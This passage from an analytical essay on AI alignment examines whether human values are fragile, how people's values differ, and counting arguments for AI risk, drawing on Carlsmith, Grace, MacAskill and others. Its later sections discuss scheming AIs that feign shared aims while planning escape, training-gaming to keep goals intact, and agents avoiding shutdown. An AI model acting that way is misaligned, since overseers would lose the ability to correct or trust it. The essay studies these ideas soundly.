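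He then restates Goodhart's law as a relation between the models. They mostly agree in ordinary life, but if an AI optimises hard for one of them, it will probably reach a future where the others disagree with that one.

This changes what a careful AI should do. Suppose it has ten models of a woman's values. All ten give a pleasant, familiar future 5 points. For a strange future, nine models give 1 point and the tenth gives 100. If the models were guesses, each equally likely to be correct, the AI would have a reason to go by the average and choose the strange future, which scores 10.9. If they are only different ways of describing her, no hidden fact could make the tenth model correct, and the AI could reasonably treat the wild disagreement as a reason to avoid the strange future.

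Steiner wants an AI to avoid states where models of human preferences disagree. He says there is "no indescribable heavenworld hiding out in the weird states of the universe" where this happens. He thinks the notion of human preferences breaks down in those states, and that this is bad in itself. In his view, an AI should aim for somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that we could reasonably attribute to people.

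This both weakens and supports the fragility thesis. Many slightly different value functions would be good enough, so an acceptable one is easier to find. But an extreme optimiser with any one of those functions might still leave the region where they agree. Steiner thinks the danger lies mainly in going to extremes, and he suggests that designers combine several safeguards, such as human supervision and limits on how much an AI changes the world. He concedes that the limits would be a serious drawback for anyone who wanted to reshape the galaxy.

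A reader of Steiner's post objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future will differ from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Another question is why it is bad for our preferences to break down. Steiner says we have preferences about how an AI should model us, including a preference against going to strange extremes. He admits this is circular, since the AI would have to learn those preferences by modelling us, but he thinks the circularity is acceptable.

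Steiner's caution might also rule out changes that people would be glad of afterwards. Ngo expects that the future would disgust us, as our present would disgust our ancestors, and he sees no clear distinction between moral progress and arbitrary drift. A medieval farmer could have said without hesitation that fewer children should die, but he would have found most of modern life so strange that an AI following Steiner's advice on his behalf might never have allowed it.

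Others defend the original version of Goodhart's law. They say Goodhart arguments assume a true target because having one is the best case for the designer. If optimisation goes wrong even when people have definite values, it should be at least as dangerous when they don't. This is right about the designer's task, but some of the AI's departures from any one precise version of human values won't be mistakes, as with the choice between friendship and discovery.

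### What we can judge without a ranking

Circular or incomplete preferences didn't stop people from recognising a barren universe as a disaster, and unfamiliarity need not stop them either. Alexander's example supports this, since you can know that the millionaire is happier than the prisoner without knowing whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. A universe with nobody in it would be much bigger than anything we are used to judging, but it wouldn't contain any strange minds or experiences to puzzle us.

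Calling the barren universe "nearly worthless" compares it with something else. If we compare it with the best possible future, and there is no fact about how good that future would be, the comparison fails. But we can instead compare it with something more familiar, such as a billion years of lives as good as the best ones people live today. If the barren universe is nearly worthless compared with that, it is nearly worthless compared with anything better. So this part of the fragility thesis doesn't require the value of the best futures to be defined.

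The benchmark doesn't help with the more ambitious claim that a pleasant future could also be nearly worthless. Forethought's "no easy eutopia" view implies this about some pleasant futures. To say that a billion comfortable years would be worth a tiny fraction of what we could have had, you need to know how much better things could get.

Between the barren universe and the pleasant one are many futures that a slightly wrong AI might choose, and some of them are hard to judge. One is a universe filled with very simple minds in constant bliss. Wei Dai argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) that complex values do not necessarily call for a complex future. If so, the complexity of human values does not show that this universe would be nearly worthless. Dai suggests that someone could have values as complicated as ours and still favour a rather simple future, in which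 the universe is filled with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure.

Suppose a woman cares about twenty ordinary goods, such as friendship and knowledge. For each good, one star's worth of resources gives her all she could want, which is worth 10 points. She also values simple bliss, at a thousandth of a point per star. Until her ordinary goods are fully supplied, a star spent on them is worth ten thousand times as much as a star spent on bliss, so nobody who watched her life on Earth would notice that she cared about bliss. But if she controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars, she will spend twenty of them on the ordinary goods, for 200 points, and the rest on bliss, for about 100 million points.

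According to this value function, an AI that valued only bliss would lose about 0.0002% of the achievable value, even though it ignored friendship, knowledge and everything else she cares about from day to day. This is another way for values to be complex without being fragile, because a single component can outweigh all the others at a large enough scale. But she might be horrified by what the function implies and decide that it never accurately described her values. Her ordinary life fits the function almost equally well with or without the bliss term, but the two versions imply different uses for nearly every star in the galaxy.

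## When people's values differ

Even if everyone had consistent values that covered every possible future, people would still disagree. In its general form, the fragility thesis applies to any two value systems that differ slightly, so it should apply to you and your neighbour as much as to you and an AI.

If the differences between ordinary people's values are big enough to matter, your neighbour's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you, and yours to her. There would then be no shared set of human values for an AI to get slightly wrong. If the differences are too small to matter, you would be reasonably happy with your neighbour's ideal future, and with those of a great many other people. You could then accept a wide range of values, and if an AI learned human values imperfectly, its values might fall within that range.

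### If your neighbour's values are too far away

Carlsmith asks what could protect people from each other if extremal Goodhart puts humans and AIs in conflict. People have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to protect them.

His first example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only, or mainly, to reduce suffering. The two groups have a lot in common, including their styles of thinking and the blogs they write for. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it of life.

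The loss is greater for one side than the other. An empty universe would be worthless to a classical utilitarian, but a negative utilitarian might not object to a universe of pure bliss, or one full of paperclips, since neither contains any suffering. Someone who mainly wants to avoid one thing will find most futures acceptable. So fragility depends on what a person's values are, as well as on how far they are from the other value system.

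Two classical utilitarians could also come into conflict. If they have slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, each will want to fill the universe with a different kind of experience, and Carlsmith suggests that each might then be a paperclip maximiser from the other's point of view. Forethought points out that two people who agree that only happiness matters could still disagree about what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. If no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, it is hard to see why they would reach the same answers.

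In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that such a disagreement could lead to a very large loss of value, because a few uses of resources are probably far more valuable than all the others. They mention a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what two utilitarians would think of each other's universes. Even if a few uses are far better than the rest, so that one picked at random would probably be poor, a use very similar to the best one could still be almost as good.

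Selfishness is a simpler source of conflict. Bob wants pleasure and status for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally. The descriptions of their values could be identical except for one name, so by that measure their values are very close, but Bob's ideal future might contain nothing for Sally. Most people aren't complete egoists, but they care more about their own families and communities than about other people's.

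If small differences in values are ruinous, you can't trust your future self either, because your values change a little whenever you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith imagines someone who concludes that the only hope for a good future is for him to become dictator at this precise moment, but whose values have already changed by the time he finishes making his plan.

Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he thinks several assumptions behind the usual case for AI risk support it: that capable agents seek power, that someone will optimise the future intensely, that value is fragile, and that nothing outside us keeps moral reflection on course. Anyone who wants to avoid distrusting everybody has to qualify one of these assumptions or add some fact about people that weakens their implications.

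An unwelcome conclusion can still be true, and we trust our friends only with the limited powers that people have today. Nobody has seen what a friend would do with a galaxy. Still, someone who thinks every small difference in values is ruinous must accept that a future designed by the wisest person they know would be little better than an empty one. Neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith claims this.

*Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Katja Grace and two colleagues, AI Impacts, 2024) sets out an argument that differences in human values are themselves a source of existential risk ("x-risk"). People who broadly agree about how to improve the present world might want very different things if they had much more power, and AI may give some of them that power. The paper's example is a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more control, the utilitarian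 might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss.

In this argument, the danger comes from an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. The only counterargument Grace and her colleagues list is that people might largely agree after extensive reflection. But the argument also depends on how AI distributes power. If AI strengthens everyone about equally, the utilitarian and the Christian will both have to settle for less than they want, and neither will be able to impose a catastrophe on the other.

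### If the acceptable values form a region

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from the idea that people would probably have somewhat different values even after unlimited reflection, so human values are spread over a region. She argues that if an AI's values fell within that region, you should expect the result to be no worse than if some other human had determined the long-run future.

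Grace describes two further regions of values. The first contains the different values one person might reach depending on accidents in how she reflects, so a slightly misaligned AI might have the same values as some version of her. The second, larger region contains values that incentives can keep in line. Even very bad people rarely do anything terrible, because it usually isn't in their interest. Grace expects this region to be smaller for more capable creatures like advanced AIs, but thinks it would still have some size.

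She concludes that showing we can't align an AI perfectly isn't enough to predict disaster. We also need to know how close is close enough, and nobody knows that.

Grace admits that you might lose a great deal if your own ideal future would be vastly better than anyone else's and you had expected to control a small part of the universe. We can work out how much better it would have to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies within our reach at 20 billion. If 8 billion people divided them equally, you would get two and a half. Suppose that a galaxy arranged according to your values is worth $R$ to you, that one arranged according to anyone else's is worth 1, and that you simply add up the value of all the galaxies. If an agent with someone else's values took everything, you would lose your share, and the fraction of value lost would be about

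$$\frac{R}{R + 8\text{ billion}}.$$

If $R$ is 100, you lose about one part in 80 million. To lose half, you would have to value your own kind of galaxy 8 billion times as much as anyone else's. Someone who thinks value is extremely fragile might accept such a ratio, but then nearly every galaxy would have been almost worthless to her anyway, because other people would have owned them. As Grace says, such a person should worry about more general problems than AI.

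A weakness in the argument is that an AI could be as close to you as another person is and still be outside the region of human values. Suppose each person is a dot on a map, and the distance between two dots measures how much those people's values differ. The dots are spread widely from east to west, because people disagree about how much friendship matters compared with discovery, but very little from north to south, because almost everyone cares whether there are conscious beings. An AI's dot could be closer to yours than your neighbour's is and still be further north than any human's.

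Grace has a partial answer. If people also learn many of their values from examples, then the differences between people arise in much the same way as an AI's errors, and should be of a similar size. With more data, an AI could learn more accurately than people do. But she doesn't show that an AI's errors would be in the same directions as the differences between people. She also mentions that the errors could be far larger, because training might produce an AI with other goals that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its designers want.

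She adds, as minor evidence, that she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than it should, and neither sounds like a disaster. Cross and colleagues' spiked proxies are examples of such a difference, but she was asking about the kind of value function an AI would have after a lot of training.

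The people who judge an AI may not all accept the same values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. A system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, but serve one group's goals at another's expense. So an AI might be well inside the acceptable region for its owners but well outside it for the people it affects.

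### What people share

A related objection is that the standard argument for AI risk uses "human values" in several senses. The argument includes the claims that people share human values, that losing them would be catastrophic, and that they are a very narrow target. Critics doubt that any one meaning of the term makes all three claims true.

If "human values" means what each person wants in her own life, such as wealth, status and happiness for herself and her family, then people don't share human values. There are 8 billion separate sets of them, and nearly all the sets that existed a hundred years ago have disappeared because the people who held them have died. If losing values in this sense were a catastrophe, the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next would be a catastrophe too.

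Or suppose it means the rules that let people live together, such as those against murder and theft. People mostly share these rules, and losing them would be terrible. But they don't look like a narrow target, because many alien civilisations might come up with a rule against stealing.

The phrase might instead refer to culture, meaning the languages, tastes and customs of particular societies. But cultures change all the time, and it's unclear why a change in them would be a catastrophe unless it also destroyed the rules.

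One reply is that an AI might have excellent rules for dealing with other persons and not count us among them. People have long had a rule against murder but have never applied it to animals, and the perpetrators of many atrocities denied that their victims were fully people. The critics answer that AIs will learn from human writing and work within human legal systems, where humans already count as persons. That makes an AI more likely to understand our rules, but people who grow up with a legal system sometimes break its laws when they can get away with it.

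Another reply is that the list is incomplete. Yudkowsky thinks people share the mental machinery behind their wants, including boredom, sympathy and the enjoyment of conscious experience. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he gave an evolutionary reason to expect this machinery to be nearly the same in everyone. A complex adaptation needs many genes that work together, and natural selection has to build it gene by gene. If gene B is useful only to an organism that has gene A, B will have little advantage until A is nearly universal. So a species won't normally contain some members with a complicated mental organ and others without it.

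If this is right, your neighbour might be much more ambitious than you or care less about music, but she will still get bored, whereas an AI might lack boredom and happily repeat a single moment forever. This would explain why other people's values are safer than an AI's, even if the AI's values seem closer to yours on average.

The argument has limits. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* describes a disputed book in which Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment. But they think minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. People with the same machinery can also want different things. Bob and Sally compete because they both have the machinery for looking after themselves. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse repeated bliss, though they presumably get bored like everyone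 else.

Psychological unity therefore helps the modest version of the fragility thesis more than the bold one. If leaving out only a few particular values would destroy all value, and people rarely lack those, we can mostly trust each other and still fear an AI. But if almost any small change in values would do it, the small differences between people are enough, even if everyone has a capacity for boredom.

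### Would people agree in the end?

Many people hope that reflection would remove the differences that remain. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Another problem is that the result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person considers things.

Forethought considers the hypothesis and finds it unlikely. People with very different worldviews now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want to cure a disease. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two will recommend different things. The life with the most pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any preferences.

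Social pressure also makes people seem more alike than they are. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president reported a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. An AI that gave people the means to ignore each other's disapproval might weaken this kind of agreement.

A third reason is that people have done very little moral reflection. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Technology would let people diverge further, since some might remain ordinary humans while others altered their bodies or uploaded their minds to computers.

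The analogy works only if nothing guides the walkers. People who start far apart can reach the same bridge if they follow the same river downstream. Forethought accepts that some things might similarly guide people toward agreement. Much moral disagreement is about facts. For example, two people who want the same things may disagree about what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning.

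But this might leave a lot of disagreement. If there are moral facts that don't depend on our attitudes, the true morality might strike most people as alien, and they might ignore it or avoid finding out about it. If there are no such facts, people have to choose how to reflect, and they will choose differently. Past moral progress isn't much help, since people with modern values will think history has been moving in the right direction.

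Forethought also points out that two people could agree on a long list of improvements and still disagree about the best future, like Alexander's train lines, which diverge after West Oakland. This disagreement is a serious problem only if the best future is much better than what they can achieve together.

### Values that are easily satisfied

Many human wants can be fully satisfied. A man with good friends, good health and interesting work might get almost nothing from a second galaxy. He would be satisfied with nearly any future that left him a modest share. "Make at least one paperclip" and "make as many paperclips as possible" are similar instructions, but an agent that follows the first leaves the rest of the universe alone.

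If enough people are like this, their ideals needn't conflict. Forethought describes an arrangement in which people who want an ordinary utopia get the Milky Way, and people who want the greatest total wellbeing get every other galaxy. Each group would get almost everything it wants, since the Milky Way is only one of 20 billion galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people's considered values are so easily satisfied. They set the value of human extinction at 0 and the value of the best future we could realistically achieve at 1. A future is worth more than 0.5 if you would rather have it for certain than take a 50/50 gamble between the best future and extinction. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range.

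They find that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, we need to use almost all the galaxies, and use them in the best way. If value has an upper limit, the result depends on how we count bad things. Suppose that one solar system's worth of good things would get us at least halfway to the upper limit, that bad things have a matching lower limit, and that we add up the good and the bad separately. Then a civilisation spread across all the stars could lose more than half the achievable value because of one solar system's worth of bad things.

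Their analysis applies only to values that a utility function can represent. They say that they consider only complete rankings that satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, and that some moral views don't qualify. So their argument for fussiness presupposes coherent values, although the judgement that an empty universe is a disaster does not. They also admit that the argument has odd implications. If a wonderful future for a hundred billion people is worth less than half as much as the best future we could achieve, we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to getting the wonderful future for certain. Plenty of people would refuse that gamble, so either they value the wonderful future at more than 60% of the best one or their preferences about gambles don't fit a utility function.

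People can also have some wants that are easily satisfied and others that have no limit. Forethought expects that as people become millions of times richer, they will spend most of their resources on whatever they tire of most slowly. That could be helping others, but it could also be longer lives for themselves, shrines to their own image, or bigger art installations than their rivals have. How much billionaires give today is not very reassuring. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

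Carlsmith adds that if limited wants solve the problem between people, designers might be able to give an AI limited wants too. An AI that needed only one galaxy to be almost completely satisfied would have less to gain from taking the others, which is another way its values could be wrong without being disastrous.

### Compromise and many powers

People whose wants have no limit can still make deals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that agents with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything. Suppose two equally strong groups each value resources by the square root of their share. A fight for everything gives each group an expected value of 0.5, even if the fight destroys nothing, while an equal split gives each $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

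Sometimes a single use of resources can satisfy people with different values. Forethought imagines people who value only bliss agreeing with people who mainly value wisdom to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If that takes few more resources than creating beings with just one of these qualities, both groups could get nearly all they want, even if the people who value wisdom might see the other group's ideal future as mostly worthless.

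Compromise may be harder between people whose values are more similar. Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters most, but they worship different gods, and they can't worship both at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. So we can't judge how much two people would each lose by sharing the world from how much their values differ.

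Bargaining can also make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought thinks that even a small risk of someone carrying out such threats could greatly reduce the expected value of a future with many powers. Trade could also fail if a small group took control. Despite this, MacAskill has become more optimistic. He used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it between 5% and 10%.

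Carlsmith thinks the danger of an AI dictator comes partly from dictatorship itself. People have never had a shared utility function. They get along partly through shared norms, and partly because checks and balances spare them from finding out what anyone else would do with absolute power. On this view, AI alignment looks more like a problem about the balance of power than one about values.

But he doubts that having many powers is enough. A future belonging to a crowd of AIs that maximise staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies might be better than a universe containing only paperclips, but perhaps not by much. People also need enough power to protect what they care about. If AIs were vastly stronger, they might strike bargains with one another and leave us out.

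A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected to the idea that adding powerful beings with different values always makes us worse off. Population growth adds many people who don't share your values, but you probably wouldn't be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a fair reply to the strongest form of the worry, but it is less convincing if the newcomers are so much more capable than us that they have no reason to trade with us.

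People could also share a respect for each other's autonomy, which would make their other differences less dangerous. A woman might care deeply about wilderness and also want her neighbour to decide what happens on his own land. If she became powerful, she would leave him some of the universe to arrange as he liked. Even a little of this respect would do much to satisfy someone whose wants are limited. An AI that had it could have very strange tastes and still leave us a future we would be glad of.

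It isn't clear how robust this would be. Respect for autonomy might itself be fragile, so that an AI with a slightly wrong version of it would respect the wrong beings or offer people choices that didn't matter. Someone who respects others' autonomy now might also stop doing so after enough reflection, perhaps because she realised how many animals her neighbour's choices harmed.

### Dividing resources between two people

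Any compromise has to settle how much each person gets, and this can decide whether an AI's mistake is serious. Suppose that an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between Ada and Ben. Each of them gains the square root of their share, so if Ada gets a fraction $s$, her gain is $\sqrt{s}$ and Ben's is $\sqrt{1-s}$. The AI cares about both of them, but it gives Ada's gain a weight of 0.9 and Ben's a weight of 0.1. It therefore maximises

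$$0.9\sqrt{s} + 0.1\sqrt{1-s}.$$

The maximum occurs when moving a little more to Ada would raise the first term by exactly as much as it lowered the second. This happens when $\sqrt{s}$ is nine times $\sqrt{1-s}$, so Ada gets 81 times as much as Ben, or $81/82$ of the resources (about 98.8%). Her gain is 0.994 and Ben's is 0.110.

How bad this is depends on how we combine the two gains to judge the whole outcome. The table compares three ways of combining them, all of which rate an equal split as best.

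| How we judge the outcome | Equal split | The AI's split | Share of the best that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two gains | 1.414 | 1.104 | 78% |
| Multiply the two gains | 0.500 | 0.110 | 22% |
| Look only at the smaller gain | 0.707 | 0.110 | 16% |

The AI has made a moderate mistake if we add the gains, but it has lost more than three-quarters of the achievable value if we multiply them. We can know everything about what Ada and Ben want and what the AI did, and still disagree about whether this is a near miss or close to a disaster.

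The gap grows as the AI becomes more biased. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the AI keeps 98% of the best possible sum and 92% of the best possible product. As the weight on Ben's gain approaches zero, the sum falls towards 71% of its best possible value and the product falls towards zero.

As with happiness and beauty, the result also depends on the shape of the trade-off. If each person's gain were equal to their share, even a slight bias toward Ada would give her everything. The sum of the gains would be unchanged, but their product would be zero.

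People who favour adding can say that a gain matters equally whoever receives it, while those who favour multiplying can say that Ada's riches don't make up for Ben having nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. If value works this way, someone who ignores just one of the things you care about could create a future that you would consider almost worthless.

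The example resembles the case in Cross and colleagues' theorem, where an AI values the right attributes with the wrong weights, if each person's gain counts as an attribute. But the theorem assumes that human value rises whenever any attribute does, whereas the product stays at zero if Ben gains nothing, however much Ada gains.

Multiplying also requires us to decide what counts as zero gain. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a garden that gives them a further 0.5 whatever the AI does, and we count this in their gains. The AI's split then keeps 63% of the best possible product instead of 22%, although the AI's decision hasn't changed.

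It is hard to find a neutral rule for combining people's values. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions, including that no single person always gets their way. Adding or multiplying people's gains avoids this result by comparing the sizes of the gains as well as the rankings, but someone then has to choose the scale for comparing them.

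Moorhouse and MacAskill face the same problem when averaging different moral views. They take three views, which differ on whether value has an upper or lower limit, and compare two options. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of an ordinary utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If they assume that all three views assign the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If they adjust the views so that each assigns the same typical spread of value across outcomes, the two options come out almost equal. If they match the views in pairs, based on the kinds of choices on which each pair agrees, the ambitious option is much better.

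## Are most goals bad if there is no single set of human values?

However people combine their values, a powerful AI might not care about the result. One common reason to expect this is that most of the goals an AI could have would be bad for us. The argument goes like this:

1. A very capable AI could have any of a vast number of goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals are good by human lights.
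3. Nothing about the way people build AIs reliably gives them a goal from that tiny share.
4. So a very capable AI will probably have a bad goal.

This is a counting argument. Its first premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't depend on what people value. The third is mostly a claim about engineering, and it mentions human values only by referring back to the second. So if human values are incoherent, the problem first arises in the second premise, because "good by human lights" could mean good according to one particular person, everyone, or at least one person.

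Some versions of the claim that most goals are bad don't require a single set of human values. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) counts the goals that are "compatible with our survival", and we can tell whether an AI has killed us without having a utility function.

Another version leaves out human values altogether. In online answers to questions about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say an AI would aim at something other than what its makers trained it to aim at because there are many ways to perform well in training. A reader pointed out that human values don't appear in this argument, in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope for AI Optimists. A company that wanted its AI to maximise paperclips would face the same problem.

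These versions are easier to defend because they claim less. If only a few goals are compatible with our survival, most goals are bad, but it doesn't follow that a future in which people survive could be nearly worthless. To show that, we need to count the goals that are good according to human values, so we need to know how much it matters that people's values differ.

### How much disagreement helps

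Suppose an exact description of one woman's values takes 8,000 bits, the length of Yudkowsky's imaginary 1,000-byte specification. Suppose also that an AI gets its goal through a random process in which each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. The probability that the AI ends up with exactly her values is then about $2^{-8000}$, or one in $10^{2408}$.

Now suppose she would be just as happy with an AI that matched any other human being. There are about 8 billion of us, so if nobody's values have a shorter description than hers, the chance of a match is at most 8 billion times higher. Since 8 billion is about $2^{33}$,

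$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2^{-8000} \approx 2^{33} \times 2^{-8000} = 2^{-7967}.$$

Human disagreement has removed 33 of the 8,000 bits. Counting the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would remove about four more. Gaps in people's preferences also remove few bits if each person has only a modest number of admissible rankings. A million rankings each would remove another 20.

If the woman would accept any description that gets up to 80 of the 8,000 bits wrong, about $2^{642}$ descriptions qualify. Allowing mistakes in 1% of the bits therefore saves nearly twenty times as many bits as accepting the values of any living person.

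| What counts as a good goal | Descriptions that qualify | Bits still to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one woman's values | 1 | 8,000 |
| Exactly the values of any of 8 billion people | $2^{33}$ | 7,967 |
| Any of a million admissible rankings for each of those people | $2^{53}$ | 7,947 |
| The woman's values with at most 80 bits wrong | $2^{642}$ | 7,358 |
| The woman's values, if half the bits can take any value | $2^{4000}$ | 4,000 |
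| The woman's values, if all but 100 bits can take any value | $2^{7900}$ | 100 |

Every bit that can take either value doubles the number of acceptable goals, which is why the last two rows differ so much from the others. The same arithmetic underlies Grace's idea that acceptable values form a region. The size of the region depends much less on the number of people than on how much variation each person would accept.

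A bit might be free to vary for two reasons. It might make no real difference, such as whether an AI thinks people should tire of a game after 900 hours or 1,000. Or it might be indeterminate, because nothing about the woman settles how much friendship is worth a great discovery. Bits that make no difference are safer to leave open, because an indeterminate bit can come out in a way that makes the result nearly worthless on one of her admissible rankings.

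Even the last row isn't much comfort if the AI's goal is drawn at random. A random draw gets 100 bits right about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. For a 1% chance of success, only six or seven bits could matter, and wanting there to be conscious beings who aren't in agony already uses up some of those. If AIs got their goals at random, nearly everyone should expect to hate the result, whether or not their preferences fit a utility function.

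But people don't pick an AI's goals at random. Each time someone compares two answers to help train a chatbot, their choice can give up to one bit of information about what they want. In principle, 8,000 perfectly chosen questions could determine the woman's entire description, and 100 could determine the part that matters in the last row. Companies ask far more than that, so the number of possible goals isn't much of an obstacle in itself.

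The more serious problem is that the replies may not bear on the right questions. An AI learns almost nothing about what to do with a galaxy from someone's choice between two answers about how to cook rice. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Inconsistency is less harmful. If a woman answers the same question differently from one week to the next, an AI learns nothing about that question from her replies, but she may be willing to accept either answer.

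### Short in which language?

The calculation assumed a simplicity prior, meaning that the process favours short descriptions. Cross and colleagues mention some evidence for this, research suggesting that machine learning systems tend to learn simple functions. But they add that a simplicity prior can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as you like, depending on which universal Turing machine (the idealised computer used to measure a program's length) you choose.

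For example, someone could design a programming language with a one-letter command that means "do what this woman values". Her values would then take a few bits instead of 8,000, and a random short program would often contain them. In another language, the one-letter command could produce paperclips and her values could take a million bits. Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of language because switching to another one changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily exceed 8,000 bits, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

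The estimate of the saving from human disagreement is more robust than the 8,000 figure. Accepting 8 billion targets instead of one saves at most 33 bits in any language that doesn't make some people's values much shorter to describe than others'.

Counting arguments that never mention human values have the same weakness. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. Roughly, for most ways of assigning the rewards, an agent does better by going where it has more options. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it. If this result predicts how real AIs will behave, we have a reason to fear them however confused our own values are.

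Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several reasons to doubt that it does. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 3 for being shut down and at most 2 for any other state. It will shut itself down. If its rewards were shuffled, it would usually prefer to stay on, but it acts on the rewards it has, so we learn little about what it will do from the shuffled versions.

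He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would treat Dreamland's states as one because they are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would want.

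### Training and random draws

Belrose and Pope object to counting arguments more generally. One such argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share our aims while it plans to escape and gain power, because many possible goals would lead an AI to scheme and few would make it trustworthy. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything.

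One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An enormous number of functions give the right answers for those 992 pairs and nonsense for the rest. Among the functions that fit the 992 pairs, the share that gets even half of the remaining sums right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. If we could infer what training produces by counting functions, no network would learn to add this way, but networks do.

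They also consider whether bad networks exist at all. Other researchers have deliberately made some, so such networks do exist, but ordinary training somehow avoids them. The ones these researchers made did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, although their internal settings were often close to those of networks that work well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice so that each side is equally likely to come up. In other cases, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance of happening. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Scheming is much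 narrower than having bad goals, since an AI could be wrong about what matters without hiding anything.

Defenders of counting arguments respond to the addition example by weighting each possibility by its simplicity. Real addition is much simpler than a function that adds 992 pairs correctly and gives nonsense elsewhere, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. They think most goals are still bad under this weighting. One reader of the essay argued that the program "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and that a computer reading the shorter one would take whatever came next in its memory as the goal.

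Another reader doubted that counting the possibilities matters once we weight them by how likely they are. Suppose you flip a biased coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads. Almost every guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but you can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks learning must fail because wrong answers outnumber right ones, but it shows only that you can get close. Your estimate will almost certainly be slightly off, so the example answers the counting argument only if small errors are acceptable, which they aren't if value is fragile.

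The same reader gave the example of an AI that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless strange strategies would still have fitted the data. A few examples were enough because the researchers knew which two goals they needed to tell apart. With human values, we may not know which goals we have failed to distinguish, and on some questions there may be no fact about which goal we meant.

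A more capable AI might also make the examples useless. If it understands that it is in training, it might give the right answers whatever its goal is, because that is the best way to survive with its goal intact. We would then again depend on whatever goals the training process favours. So the strength of the counting argument depends on when an AI becomes able to reason like this, and on whether it already has decent goals by then.

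### Knowing human values and having them

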